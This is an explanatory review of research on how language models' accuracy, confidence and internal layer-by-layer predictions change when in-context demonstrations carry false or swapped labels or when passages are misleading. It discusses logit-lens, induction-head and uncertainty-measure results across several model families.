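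Kossen and colleagues' method measures how predictions change with each added demonstration, using only one pass through each prompt. A language model predicts every token in its input from the tokens before it, including the labels of the demonstrations. In a prompt with 100 labelled reviews, its prediction at the fiftieth "Label:" is therefore the one it would make after 49 demonstrations. For film reviews, the maximum number of demonstrations was 140 for LLaMA-2 and 67 for Falcon. Kossen and colleagues averaged the results over 500 randomly drawn prompts.

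The table shows how much worse the models did on film reviews with random labels than with true ones, at the maximum number of demonstrations. The ranges are 95% intervals, calculated from the published standard errors.

| Model | Fall in accuracy (points) | Fall in log likelihood | Rise in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 3.6 ± 2.7 | 0.13 ± 0.02 | 0.21 ± 0.01 |
| Falcon-7B | 6.8 ± 3.1 | 0.20 ± 0.02 | 0.20 ± 0.01 |
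| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 6.8 ± 2.7 | 0.25 ± 0.04 | 0.40 ± 0.02 |
| Falcon-40B | 20.2 ± 4.1 | 0.34 ± 0.04 | 0.38 ± 0.02 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 28.4 ± 4.1 | 0.42 ± 0.04 | 0.47 ± 0.01 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 19.8 ± 3.9 | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.50 ± 0.02 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 34.8 ± 4.5 | 0.51 ± 0.06 | 0.56 ± 0.01 |

Falcon-40B-Instruct comes closest to the film example, in which the answer stays right while its probability falls. Its accuracy fell by only 7 points, while its log likelihood fell by 0.25, which means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct label fell by 22%. This doesn't prove that the answers that stayed right lost probability, because the answers that became wrong could account for most of the drop. If the correct label's probability had fallen from 0.95 to 0.05 on 7% of the questions and nothing else had changed, log likelihood would have fallen by 0.21.

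The rise in entropy rules this out. With two labels, entropy can't exceed 0.69, so no single prediction's entropy can rise by more than that. For the average to rise by 0.40, at least 57% of the predictions must have become less certain. Most of these predictions must have kept the same answer, unless many newly right answers cancelled out newly wrong ones, which is unlikely when the labels carry no information.

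Detecting the change also takes much less data with entropy than with accuracy. For Falcon-40B-Instruct, accuracy falls by about 5 standard errors and entropy rises by about 50, so an experimenter would need around a hundred times as many prompts to detect the effect equally clearly through accuracy.

LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy and certainty both fell substantially when the labels were random instead of true. Its entropy rose by 0.56 and could not exceed 0.69, so it was at most 0.13 with true labels. Its mean confidence was therefore above 0.90 with true labels and at most about 0.75 with random ones.

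### How often does probability fall while accuracy holds?

Kossen and colleagues write that probabilities often change greatly when accuracy barely moves, but their figures show few clear cases of this at the maximum number of demonstrations. Five of their tasks involve labelling a single text, and cover film reviews, subjective sentences, financial news, hate speech and news topics. Across these tasks and ten models, random labels significantly lowered both log likelihood and accuracy in the same 48 of 50 combinations. The exceptions were the two instruction-tuned Falcon models on hate speech. The median loss of accuracy was 20 points, and only ten combinations lost less than 10 points.

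The other four tasks ask about pairs of texts, such as whether two medical questions mean the same thing. In ten of the 40 combinations for these tasks, log likelihood fell significantly but accuracy did not, judging by the published standard errors. The largest of these falls in log likelihood was only 0.06, which would lower a probability of 0.60 to 0.57. Many of the smaller models were hardly better than guessing on these tasks anyway.

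Accuracy and probability separate more clearly when only some of the labels are random. Kossen and colleagues gave LLaMA-2-70B film reviews with an increasing share of random labels. The log likelihood of the correct label fell as soon as 20% of the labels were random, the smallest share they tried, while accuracy stayed roughly constant until the share reached 60%. If the two labels are equally common, half of the random labels are right by chance, so only about 10% of all labels were wrong when log likelihood first fell, and about 30% when accuracy did.

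The margin account predicts this, though the evidence comes from only one model and one task, and Kossen and colleagues present it only as a chart. Some of the fall in probability may also be reasonable, since a model predicting the next label should be less certain when some of the labels are wrong.

Random labels can also raise log likelihood compared with no demonstrations. This happened with the small Falcon models on film reviews, probably because the demonstrations showed them what the task was. The models still did worse than with true labels.

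Kossen and colleagues suggest four reasons why Min and colleagues saw so little damage: they measured no probabilities, used only sixteen demonstrations by default, tested only one model with more than 20 billion parameters, and included tasks on which models performed close to guessing. Work by Yoo and colleagues independently supports the last reason. The second is less certain, because when Min and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations, the loss hardly changed, except in classification with four demonstrations, where it was larger, at 4.4 points. Damage may grow only in much longer prompts.

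The effect of model size depends on the task. On film reviews, accuracy fell by 28 points for LLaMA-2-7B, 20 for the 13B version and 35 for the 70B version, but on subjective sentences the 70B version lost the least. Size made a clearer difference on tasks with pairs of texts. On RTE, which tests whether one text follows from another, accuracy fell by 4.0 points for the 7B version, 1.6 for the 13B and 14.0 for the 70B. Only the 70B version seems to have been accurate enough on this task to lose much.

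### Swapped labels

In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) studied whether larger models are more likely to follow swapped labels in the demonstrations. They swapped an increasing share of the labels in six two-label tasks, usually with 32 demonstrations, and scored the models' answers against the true labels.

When every label in the demonstrations was swapped, small models mostly kept giving the true labels, and their accuracy fell only slightly. The accuracy of text-davinci-002, one of OpenAI's largest models at the time, fell from 90.3% with true labels to 22.5%. Reversing every answer would have lowered it to 9.7%, so the actual drop was 84% of the drop from full reversal. The original GPT-3 models fell to chance accuracy but no lower.

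Instruction tuning, which trains a model further on tasks phrased as instructions, made models more resistant to swapped labels. Google's PaLM fell to as low as 31% accuracy when all the labels were swapped, but its instruction-tuned version, Flan-PaLM, never fell clearly below chance. But the tuned models were better at learning arbitrary labels, such as "foo" for negative and "bar" for positive. Wei and colleagues concluded that instruction tuning improves a model's ability to learn from demonstrations, but increases its reliance on the usual meaning of labels even more.

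They reported only accuracy, so it is unclear how certain the models that fell to guessing were of their answers.

Kossen and colleagues measured probabilities with swapped labels, but they scored answers against the swapped labels. A model that learned the false rule perfectly would therefore do as well as it did with true labels. The next table shows how far the models fell short of that on film reviews at the maximum number of demonstrations. (These results come from 100 prompts, so the intervals for accuracy are wide.)

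| Model | Shortfall in accuracy (points) | Shortfall in log likelihood | Extra entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B | 34 ± 10 | 0.41 ± 0.04 | 0.52 ± 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 14 ± 8 | 0.31 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 2 ± 3 | 0.08 ± 0.04 | 0.17 ± 0.04 |
| Falcon-7B | 49 ± 12 | 0.48 ± 0.04 | 0.28 ± 0.04 |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 63 ± 11 | 0.70 ± 0.04 | 0.37 ± 0.04 |
| Falcon-40B | 15 ± 8 | 0.33 ± 0.04 | 0.39 ± 0.04 |
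| Falcon-40B-Instruct | 29 ± 10 | 0.45 ± 0.04 | 0.48 ± 0.04 |

LLaMA-2-70B followed the swapped labels almost as accurately as the true ones, but with lower confidence. If it had been right on 95% of reviews with true labels, it would have given the swapped label on about 93%, and so would have identified the actual sentiment in only about 7%. The same model showed a similar pattern on subjective sentences and hate speech, where log likelihood was lower with swapped labels by 0.08 and 0.18, respectively, but accuracy didn't differ significantly. Among the same 50 combinations of model and single-text task, the only other such case was LLaMA-7B on subjective sentences.

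The results mostly agree with those of Wei and colleagues on size and instruction tuning. Within each family, the larger models followed the swapped labels more closely, and the two instruction-tuned Falcon models followed them less closely than the untuned versions. Falcon-7B-Instruct gave the swapped label on at most 37% of reviews, even after more than sixty demonstrations.

Kossen and colleagues nevertheless reject the claim that large models override what they learned in training. In their charts, certainty about swapped labels levelled off below certainty about true ones, and they infer that more demonstrations would not close the gap. However, they could not test longer prompts because the models accepted at most 2,048 or 4,096 tokens. If later demonstrations have less effect, as in the crossover model, certainty could still have been rising too slowly to notice. Tests on models with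 longer context windows could show whether the plateau reflects slow learning or a permanent limit.

Kossen and colleagues found better evidence that the resistance comes from training. They built a task from 109 private messages between two of them, in which the model had to identify the sender. No model could have seen these messages in training, so none could have learned to associate a message with either name. Swapping the names made much less difference than swapping labels did on most of the other tasks. Similarly, when they replaced "negative" and "positive" with "A" and "B", models learned either assignment about equally easily. The models learned both assignments more slowly than the usual labels but faster than the swapped ones.

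An instruction at the start of the prompt saying that "negative means positive and positive means negative" improved the model's predictions when there were few demonstrations, but made no difference in long prompts. Such instructions had little effect on LLaMA-2-70B.

### Order and repetition

If a prompt contains equal numbers of true and swapped labels, the result depends on their order. Kossen and colleagues compared prompts that switched from true to swapped labels halfway, switched the other way, or alternated between them. After equal numbers of each, the model's predictions leaned towards whichever labelling rule had come last. A few mislabelled examples at the end of a good prompt may therefore do more harm than their number suggests. For the same reason, experimenters who mix true and false labels should shuffle them differently in each prompt.

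Similarity to the question matters too. In another test, one of the ten demonstrations in the prompt was the question itself, with its label. When the labels were swapped, this copy made models more likely to give the swapped label, but they didn't always do so. When the question appeared four times, every model gave the label in the prompt every time. For example, if all the demonstrations had swapped labels and four of them were copies of "A warm and clever film", these models would call that review negative. By contrast, after 67 swapped labels on other reviews, Falcon-7B still gave the true label about half of the time or more.

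### Fine-tuning and newer models

*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (Bornschein, Lyle and colleagues, December 2025) compared demonstrations with fine-tuning, using the same examples with swapped answers for both. The task was to decide whether a series of steps, such as "take 7 steps, turn around, take 5 steps", leads back to the starting point. The swapped answer was "No" if it did and "Yes" if it didn't.

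They used Gemma-2 27B, an open model Google released in 2024, and up to 150 examples. With demonstrations alone, the model did very poorly on the swapped answers. Fine-tuning worked significantly better, and the best method was to fine-tune the model on prompts that already contained several demonstrations, then give it demonstrations again at test time. Adding an instruction that all answers were flipped considerably improved both kinds of fine-tuning. In Kossen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, such instructions had no lasting effect on models that learned from the prompt alone.

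With fewer than ten examples, ordinary fine-tuning also scored higher than demonstrations, because the fine-tuned model was closer to guessing and got more of the swapped answers right by chance. The prompted model could already solve the puzzle and gave the original answers, which counted as wrong. A higher score against swapped labels therefore doesn't always show that a model has learned the swap.

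Bornschein and colleagues treat the swapped answers as the ones the user wants. If the labels are mistakes, the methods that learn them best do the most harm. Fine-tuning also writes the mistakes into the model's weights, so they remain after the user deletes the examples. The flipped-label results measure only accuracy, so they don't show how certain the model was of the true answer under any of the methods.

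There is less evidence on probabilities for models newer than LLaMA-2. Bigelow and colleagues measured the probability of rotated labels in their work on the crossover model, mainly in small open models such as Llama-3.1-8B. Krishna Kumar tested swapped labels on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct but recorded only answers. Kossen and colleagues compared accuracy, log likelihood and entropy in detail, but they did not include any model trained with human feedback, as most chat models are. Their numbers show what can happen when labels are wrong, but they are not estimates for current models.

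### True demonstrations with a deceptive pattern

Demonstrations can mislead even when every label is correct. Long and colleagues chose five correctly labelled demonstrations whose labels all differed from the question's true label. Before a positive review, for example, the model would see only negative reviews. This lowered accuracy substantially. Accuracy fell further when these demonstrations were chosen for their similarity to the question instead of at random, and it was then lower than with demonstrations drawn at random from all labels.

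Part of the drop in accuracy came from answers outside the permitted set, which the models gave more often because the right label never appeared in the prompt. Comparing the probabilities of the permitted labels could separate this effect from that of the misleading examples, but this study scored only the generated text.

A related pattern occurs in multiple-choice prompts when the correct option is in the same position in every demonstration. If it is always first, every demonstration ends in "A", and a model may learn to answer "A" to any question. Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-3 prefers frequent labels, which would also favour "A". This bias is similar for all questions, so label-bias correction should remove much of it. Shuffling the options prevents it.

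Neither remedy works for hindsight neglect, the betting task from *Inverse Scaling*. Its demonstrations include both good and bad bets, so they need not bias the model towards one answer. Because every good bet wins and every bad one loses, the ten demonstrations fit the rule "judge a bet by its odds" exactly as well as the rule "judge a bet by its result". In a Bayesian model, they would not change the relative probability of the two rules. Adding more demonstrations of the same kind wouldn't help, but a single good bet that loses would count against the rule of judging by result.

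The contest behind *Inverse Scaling* scored this task by log loss, and larger models did worse. They didn't necessarily give more wrong answers, because log loss also rises when a model is more confident in the same mistakes. OpenAI's March 2023 technical report on GPT-4 shows that model reversing the trend, but it gives only accuracy for this task, so the result doesn't show whether the deceptive demonstrations still lowered the probability of the right answer.

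## Where inside the model do false demonstrations change the prediction?

Halawi and colleagues looked for the stage inside language models at which false labels take effect. They tested eleven open models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters, including GPT-J and Llama-2-7B, on fourteen text-classification datasets. For each model and dataset, they built 1,000 prompts, each with newly drawn demonstrations, usually up to 40.

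With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 0.28 lower with permuted labels than with true ones. The gap was 0.15 with random labels and 0.12 when half of the labels were true and half permuted. The false demonstrations therefore changed some of the model's answers rather than only lowering its confidence in them. But the study also shows where in the model the correct label loses its lead, and a smaller loss there could lower confidence without changing the answer.

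On tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the permuted label about twice as often after 40 permuted demonstrations as after none, so its errors were not just random.

### The logit lens

All these models are transformers, which process a prompt in a stack of layers. At each position in the text, the model holds a long list of numbers called the hidden state, and every layer adds to it. Part of each addition comes from attention heads, which bring in information from earlier positions. The rest comes from an MLP, a small network that works on one position at a time.

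After the last layer, $L$, the model normalises the hidden state $h_L$ and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$. The result is a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{logits} = W_U \cdot \text{LayerNorm}(h_L).$$

The difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The log-odds margin is therefore the correct label's logit minus the highest logit among the other labels, and every attention head and MLP can raise or lower it. If a few heads lower the margin but the other components keep it positive, the model still gives the correct answer, but with less confidence.

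The logit lens, which the blogger nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies this output step to an earlier layer's hidden state, $h_\ell$, instead of $h_L$. This gives the prediction the model would make if the layers after $\ell$ added nothing.

Here is what the logit lens might show for the film review in a 28-layer model. The numbers are invented, but the last row matches the earlier example.

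| Layer | Margin, true labels | P("positive"), true labels | Margin, swapped labels | P("positive"), swapped labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 14 | 1.20 | 0.77 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 20 | 2.20 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| 28 | 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.41 | 0.60 |

The two prompts give almost the same prediction up to layer 14, after which the swapped labels make it worse. "Positive" is ahead at every layer, so a plot of top-label accuracy would show no effect on this review. Halawi and colleagues mainly plotted accuracy, which reflects the damage only when it changes whether an answer counts as right.

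### Critical layers

In the real models, accuracy changed similarly with true and false demonstrations through the early layers. At what Halawi and colleagues call the critical layers, it kept rising with true demonstrations but fell with false ones. In GPT-J, the gap between the two reached half of its final size between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. In Llama-2-7B, this happened between layers 13 and 17.

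If the late layers cause the drop in accuracy, removing them should help. The next table gives the average accuracy (%) over the fourteen datasets after Halawi and colleagues removed the late layers entirely, or removed only the attention heads or only the MLPs in those layers. They cut GPT-J after layer 16, GPT2-XL after layer 30 and GPT-NeoX after layer 32.

| Model and labels | Full model | Without late layers | Without late heads | Without late MLPs |
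|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion parameters), permuted | 37.4 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 38.0 |
| GPT-J, true | 65.5 | 64.0 | 64.5 | 65.8 |
| GPT2-XL (1.5 billion), permuted | 42.0 | 44.6 | 46.1 | 42.9 |
| GPT2-XL, true | 54.2 | 53.7 | 54.1 | 52.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion), permuted | 45.2 | 46.1 | 44.4 | 44.8 |
| GPT-NeoX, true | 61.7 | 62.2 | 60.9 | 56.8 |

With its late layers removed, GPT-J gained 10 points under permuted labels and lost little under true ones. Removing only the attention heads in those layers worked as well, while removing only the MLPs had almost no effect. This suggests that the false labels change the prediction through attention, the part of a layer that takes in information from earlier in the prompt.

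The result is much weaker in GPT-NeoX, the largest of the three models. Removing its late layers raised accuracy by 0.9 points, less than the standard error of about 1.5, and removing only the heads lowered accuracy slightly. Cutting GPT-NeoX after layer 27 improved on the full model in 14 of 16 tasks (the fourteen datasets and two toy tasks), so the choice of layer matters. If Halawi and colleagues chose the cuts using the same accuracy curves, the gains would be somewhat smaller on new data.

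Even in GPT-J, the late layers account for only part of the loss in accuracy. Without them, accuracy was still 16 points lower with permuted labels than with true ones, more than half of the original 28-point gap. So the false labels had already affected the prediction by layer 16.

### False induction heads

An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier passage resembling the current one and copies what came next. Halawi and colleagues looked for heads that do this with false labels. In their toy task of labeling plants, sports and animals, a false induction head processing "beet" attends to the labels after "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and raises the probability of the permuted label, "sport".

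To find such heads, they scored how each head $h$ distributes its attention. Let $\text{Att}^h(x, y_i)$ be the attention the head pays to the label of demonstration $i$ while the model is processing the new input $x$. With $K$ labels, the prefix-matching score is

$$\text{PM}^h = \sum_{i:\,\text{same class}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{K-1} \sum_{i:\,\text{other classes}} \text{Att}^h(x, y_i).$$

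For example, if a head puts 0.6 of its attention on the labels of plants, 0.1 on the labels of sports and 0.1 on the labels of animals, it scores 0.6 − 0.2/2 = 0.5 for "beet". A head that puts 0.3 on each group scores zero, because it attends to labels without regard to class. In GPT-J, GPT2-XL and GPT-NeoX, the scores were low in the early layers and rose around the critical layers.

A head can attend to a false label without causing a wrong answer, so Halawi and colleagues tested the effect of the five highest-scoring heads in GPT-J, about 1% of the total, by setting their outputs to zero. This reduced the accuracy gap between true and permuted labels by 38.9% on average and lowered accuracy with true labels by only 1.3 points. They had picked the heads using only the toy task, so the effect on the fourteen other datasets can't come from choosing heads to suit those datasets.

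Removing the same heads had less effect with other kinds of false labels, reducing the gap by an average of 31% with random labels and 15% with half-correct ones. A single dataset can distort these averages, because even a small change in accuracy is a large percentage of a small gap. For instance, removing five random heads widened the gap by 17% on average with half-correct labels, but nearly all of that increase came from one dataset, where the gap widened by more than 200%.

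The researchers also passed each head's output through the logit lens to see which label it favoured. On the toy task, the five heads raised the false label's logit by 6.5 more than the true label's. In 100 random sets of five heads, the average difference was −0.04, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A difference of 6.5 logits would multiply the odds of the false label by about 665 if it were added directly to the margin. The actual effect is probably much smaller, because the logit lens normalises each head's output separately, which enlarges small contributions, so the score is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

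Removing the five heads left most of the gap. Removing 15, 35 or 75 heads helped more on the toy task, so other heads contribute too. Zeroing a head can also do harm if its output is normally far from zero, because later layers then receive input unlike any in training. Halawi and colleagues suggest replacing a head's output with its average instead.

*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied off-by-one addition, in which 1 + 1 is 3, and found two further groups of heads that help process false demonstrations. The same heads also help with ciphers and base-8 addition, so removing them to make a model more truthful could damage its ability to learn an unusual rule that the user wants it to follow.

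### Does the model know the answer it doesn't give?

Halawi and colleagues found that when a model is given false demonstrations, the right label is sometimes easier to read halfway through the computation than at the end. This is weaker than their starting conjecture, that the model knows the right answer but outputs the wrong one.

With permuted labels, GPT-J's accuracy was 47.7% at layer 16 and 37.4% at the final layer. At least 10.3% of the questions must therefore have gone from right to wrong, about a sixth of the questions the full model got wrong. The true share may be higher, since some questions may have gone from wrong to right. But more than half of the answers were already wrong at layer 16, and for those the logit lens gives no sign of hidden knowledge.

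The best evidence for the conjecture is a control experiment on film reviews in which the researchers replaced the labels "positive" and "negative" with "A" and "B". With the real words, accuracy in GPT-J's middle layers was better than chance despite the false demonstrations, but with the letters it wasn't. If the model had simply learned a new naming scheme from the prompt, the labels' prior meaning should have made no difference. The middle layers must have been using an association between praise and the word "positive" that the model learned in training.

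However, accuracy also fell in the late layers when the labels were letters. "A" has no true meaning that the model could have stored and suppressed, so a model that ends up labelling praise "B" has just learned the assignment in its prompt. A late fall in accuracy is therefore not enough to show that the model is overriding stored knowledge. Even with the real words, the association it uses may be shallow. A hidden state can make "positive" likely after "warm and clever" without containing any judgement that the demonstrations are false.

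Late layers sometimes reduce accuracy even when every demonstration is true. Halawi and colleagues found that stopping at the critical layer improved accuracy with true labels on most datasets. (They also report a net benefit from removing GPT2-XL's late layers, but their averages show a slight loss, from 54.2% to 53.7%.) The model can't be copying false labels when there are none, so something else must explain the improvement, and it may also explain some of the gain under false labels. Halawi and colleagues suggest that training a model to predict text in general may not be ideal for classification.

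The logit lens is another source of doubt. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that it assumes an intermediate hidden state is already in the format the output step expects. If a label is present in another format, the lens could miss it until a later layer converts it. An apparent change of answer could therefore be a change of format. The method is also correlational, so it can't show that the model uses the information the lens reveals.

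A variant called the tuned lens addresses the format problem by training a small conversion step for each layer. *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025) describes the tuned lens's readings as more reliable. Halawi and colleagues report that the inventors of the tuned lens saw the same late decline in other models, so the decline is probably not just an artefact of the original method.

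The scoring and the prompt format also affect the results. Without the median threshold, accuracy in GPT-J's early layers dropped to chance on some datasets, although stopping early still often beat the full model. On film reviews, accuracy under false labels rose and then fell in ten of fifteen prompt formats. Four formats didn't show this pattern, and one gave poor results with both true and false labels.

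### Evidence from newer models

In *Controlling the Risk of Corrupted Contexts for Language Models via Early-Exiting*, Wynn, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) repeated the layer-by-layer tests and found the same late decline on all their tasks. Their classification experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and a version of each with extra training to make its middle layers more useful. Each model stopped at the first layer where its confidence in a label passed a threshold. With false demonstrations, stopping early gave higher accuracy than running all the layers on most datasets, over a wide range of thresholds.

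This extends the finding to one newer model family, but it may not extend much further. *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs* (2026) reports that Llama 2 and the latest models behave differently when they stop early. There is also evidence that the right answer does not build up gradually. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) applied the logit lens to factual questions without misleading demonstrations and found that the correct and incorrect answers both had low probabilities until they spiked at the same layer. In such a model, the early layers contain no readable answer for the late layers to overturn.

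Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026), in *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, come closest to measuring the probability of the right answer at each layer. They tested Qwen3 and Llama 3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. In one task, the model has to infer an arithmetic operation, such as addition, from demonstrations, but one of them uses a different operation, such as multiplication. A single false demonstration lowered accuracy by 16 points on average across their tasks and by up to 58 points in the worst case. In 81% of the cases where Qwen3-4B went from a right answer to a wrong one, it gave the answer that the false operation produces.

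For the logit lens, they changed the prompt so that the model had to name the operation. The table gives some of the probabilities they report, with layers counted back from the latest one shown.

| Layer | Correct operation, all demonstrations true | Correct operation, one false | False operation, one false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12th from last | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 10th from last | 0.085 | 0.026 | 0.025 |
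| 9th from last | 0.232 | 0.154 | 0.126 |
| 5th from last | 0.624 | 0.517 | 0.297 |
| 3rd from last | 0.230 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Last | 0.532 | 0.393 | 0.221 |

One false demonstration lowered the correct operation's final probability from 0.53 to 0.39, but the correct operation was still more probable on average than the false one. A drop like this reduces the model's confidence before it changes the answer, although the false operation may have been more probable on some individual prompts.

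The two operations were almost tied when they first had noticeable probabilities, and the correct one then moved ahead. This order doesn't fit the account in which late layers overturn a right answer. (Single readings from the logit lens can be erratic, as with the dip at the third layer from the end, which appears even with true demonstrations.) Small classifiers trained on the hidden states detected both operations in the early and middle layers, so the model had information about both well before it favoured either in its output.

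Jiao and colleagues designed these tasks to be unsolvable without demonstrations. Because the model starts with no answer of its own, the tasks can't show whether models suppress knowledge. The results do support a modest role for attention heads. Masking up to ten selected heads produced relative accuracy gains of up to 11% in Llama-3.2-3B, 5% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Qwen3-4B. Some of the harmful heads were in early and middle layers and attended too much to certain positions in the prompt.

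### Directions related to truth

Another way to test the conjecture is to look for a direction in the hidden states that separates true statements from false ones. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart with over 95% accuracy in all the middle and late layers of Llama-3-8B. They also asked the model to complete statements about which language a person speaks. The correct answer's probability fell by a factor of 4.55 when the preceding two statements were false instead of true. That would take a probability of 0.80 to 0.18, but they don't report how many answers changed.

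Next, Ravfogel and colleagues shifted the hidden states at layer 11 towards the average for true statements. The probability of the correct answer tended to rise, even after false statements. Shifting the hidden states in this direction therefore influences the prediction, but this doesn't show that the model had already selected the right answer and then suppressed it. They propose that false statements tend to appear together in training text, so a model learns to predict more of them after the first. On this view, the correct answer becomes less probable after a false statement because the model predicts that the text will continue with another one.

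Ravfogel and colleagues also built a one-layer model in which false context lowers confidence without any copying of false answers. In this model, a false statement produces a longer hidden vector than a true one, and normalisation divides by that length. This shrinks the differences between logits, which flattens the probabilities much as a higher temperature would. They doubt that large models use exactly this mechanism, but it shows that induction heads are not the only possible way that false context can lower confidence.

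Contradiction also seems to affect the later layers. Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, tested four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters, using passages instead of demonstrations. They told each model to support or refute a statement, and took the difference between the hidden states before a true and a false completion. They then measured the angle between the "truth vectors" obtained with and without a passage. The two vectors were nearly perpendicular in the early layers and most alike in the middle. When the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training, the angle grew again in the later layers of three of the four models. This late change fits the idea of critical layers, but the angle doesn't show whether the right answer became less probable.

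The right layer to look for what a model knows depends on the task. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) found that truth directions appear in early to middle layers for simple facts but much later for arithmetic. A reading at layer 16 could therefore be too early for one task and too late for another.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Misleads*, tested a more direct intervention in Qwen3-4B Base. Their demonstrations consistently followed a false scientific rule, while the final question called for the real answer. They searched the last third of the layers for MLP neurons that became more active after the demonstrations and favoured the false answer, then reset these neurons to their values from the same prompt without demonstrations. Resetting 50 neurons raised the margin of the true answer by only 0.07, enough to move a probability from 0.50 to 0.52.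 They searched only for late MLP neurons, so attention heads could still have a larger effect.

The same false rules also mislead the larger models of 2026, but Li and colleagues report only these models' answers. Among responses that matched either the true or the demonstrated answer, GPT-5.6 Sol gave the true one 55% of the time, Kimi K3 45%, GLM-5.3 41%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash 14%. Outside researchers could apply the logit lens to Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which have open weights, but not to the other two, whose hidden states they can't access.

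## Does misleading context make a model unsure or confidently wrong?

Misleading context can do either, depending on how far it shifts the model's log-odds. If the right answer has only one rival and a false passage reduces its margin $m$ by $d$, then for whichever answer the model now gives,

$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(|m - d|).$$

If $d$ is between $m$ and $2m$, the model is wrong but less confident than it was in the right answer. If $d$ is more than $2m$, the model is wrong and more confident than it was in the right answer. When the model initially gives the right answer a probability of 0.95, $d$ must exceed 5.89 for this to happen.

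A smaller push toward the wrong answer is enough to make the model confidently wrong if the context also shrinks the original margin, as Kawada and Kellis found in arithmetic. Their equation for the new margin is $m' = wm - t$, where $m$ is the original margin, $w$ is the fraction of it that remains, and $t$ is the push toward the wrong answer. The model is more confident in the wrong answer than it was in the right one when $t$ exceeds $(1 + w)m$. With $w = 0.4$, this threshold is 4.12 for the same question.

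A few swapped labels may not move the log-odds that far, but a passage or hint that names a wrong answer could, as the arithmetic tests suggest. So one experiment can find doubt and another can find confident errors without contradicting each other. But many studies of passages and hints measure confidence in ways that may not reflect the model's probabilities.

### False passages

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) used 2,000 questions from HotpotQA and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Both datasets come with passages that support the right answers. GPT-4.1 mini rewrote these passages to support plausible wrong answers. Three open models (Fanar1-9b, Gemma3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B) then answered each question 15 times each with no passage, the true passage and the false passage.

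On most questions, the models were right nearly every time when given true passages and wrong nearly every time when given false ones. Without passages, their accuracy was more spread out across questions.

To see whether the models became less certain, Zhou and colleagues selected the questions on which more than 60% of the 15 answers were right before the misleading passage was added and fewer than 40% were right afterward. On these questions, the uncertainty values became more tightly clustered and tended to be lower, most clearly in Gemma3-12B. The researchers had expected uncertainty to rise, because the passage contradicted something the model had known. Fanar1-9b's average hardly changed. In a further test on Natural Questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B also showed about the same uncertainty before and after. Zhou and colleagues conclude that misleading context often produces confident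 errors.

The models' answers clearly changed. Whether their confidence rose is less certain, because of the way Zhou and colleagues measured it.

### Logits as evidence

Their main measure, epistemic uncertainty, is meant to show how little evidence a model has for its next token. It treats the $K$ highest logits $a_1, \dots, a_K$ as amounts of evidence:

$$\text{EU} = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} (a_k + 1)} = \frac{1}{\bar{a} + 1}.$$

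The second form shows that the measure depends only on $\bar{a}$, the mean of those logits, while the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. The following invented examples have $K = 2$ and no other tokens.

| Two logits | Probabilities | Epistemic uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 0.048 |
| 22 and 18 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.048 |
| 42 and 38 | 0.98 and 0.02 | 0.024 |

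The first two rows have the same epistemic uncertainty, although the two probabilities are equal in one row and close to 0 and 1 in the other. Adding 20 to both logits in the second row gives the third row, which has half the uncertainty but the same probabilities.

Treating outputs as evidence comes from classifiers trained to give their outputs that meaning. Ordinary language-model training depends only on the probabilities, so it doesn't directly fix the overall level of the logits. The level might still be informative in practice. For example, it might be higher when a model copies words from a passage. That would explain why uncertainty also fell when a true passage turned wrong answers into right ones, but the measure would then reflect copying more than confidence.

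Zhou and colleagues also compute aleatoric uncertainty, which is meant to show how evenly the evidence is split between tokens. But they calculate it from each raw logit's share of the total, so large differences in probability barely change it. Aleatoric uncertainty is 0.68 in both of the first two rows of the table, while the entropy of the probabilities is 0.69 in the first row and 0.09 in the second.

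The paper's results allow a rough check. It tests how well a score that multiplies the two uncertainties detects wrong answers, compared with the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Across three models and three datasets, log-probability had the higher AUROC in seven of nine cases, with an average of 0.68 against 0.64 for the combined score. For Gemma3-12B on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, the combined score had an AUROC of 0.489, slightly worse than chance.

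Another problem is that the prompts differed. Without a passage, the prompt asked only for a concise answer. With a passage, it also told the model to cite its source, so the answers may have been longer. Zhou and colleagues average the ten lowest token uncertainties in each answer, and a longer answer has more tokens to pick from. The average could therefore fall even if the model were no surer of the fact it was asked about.

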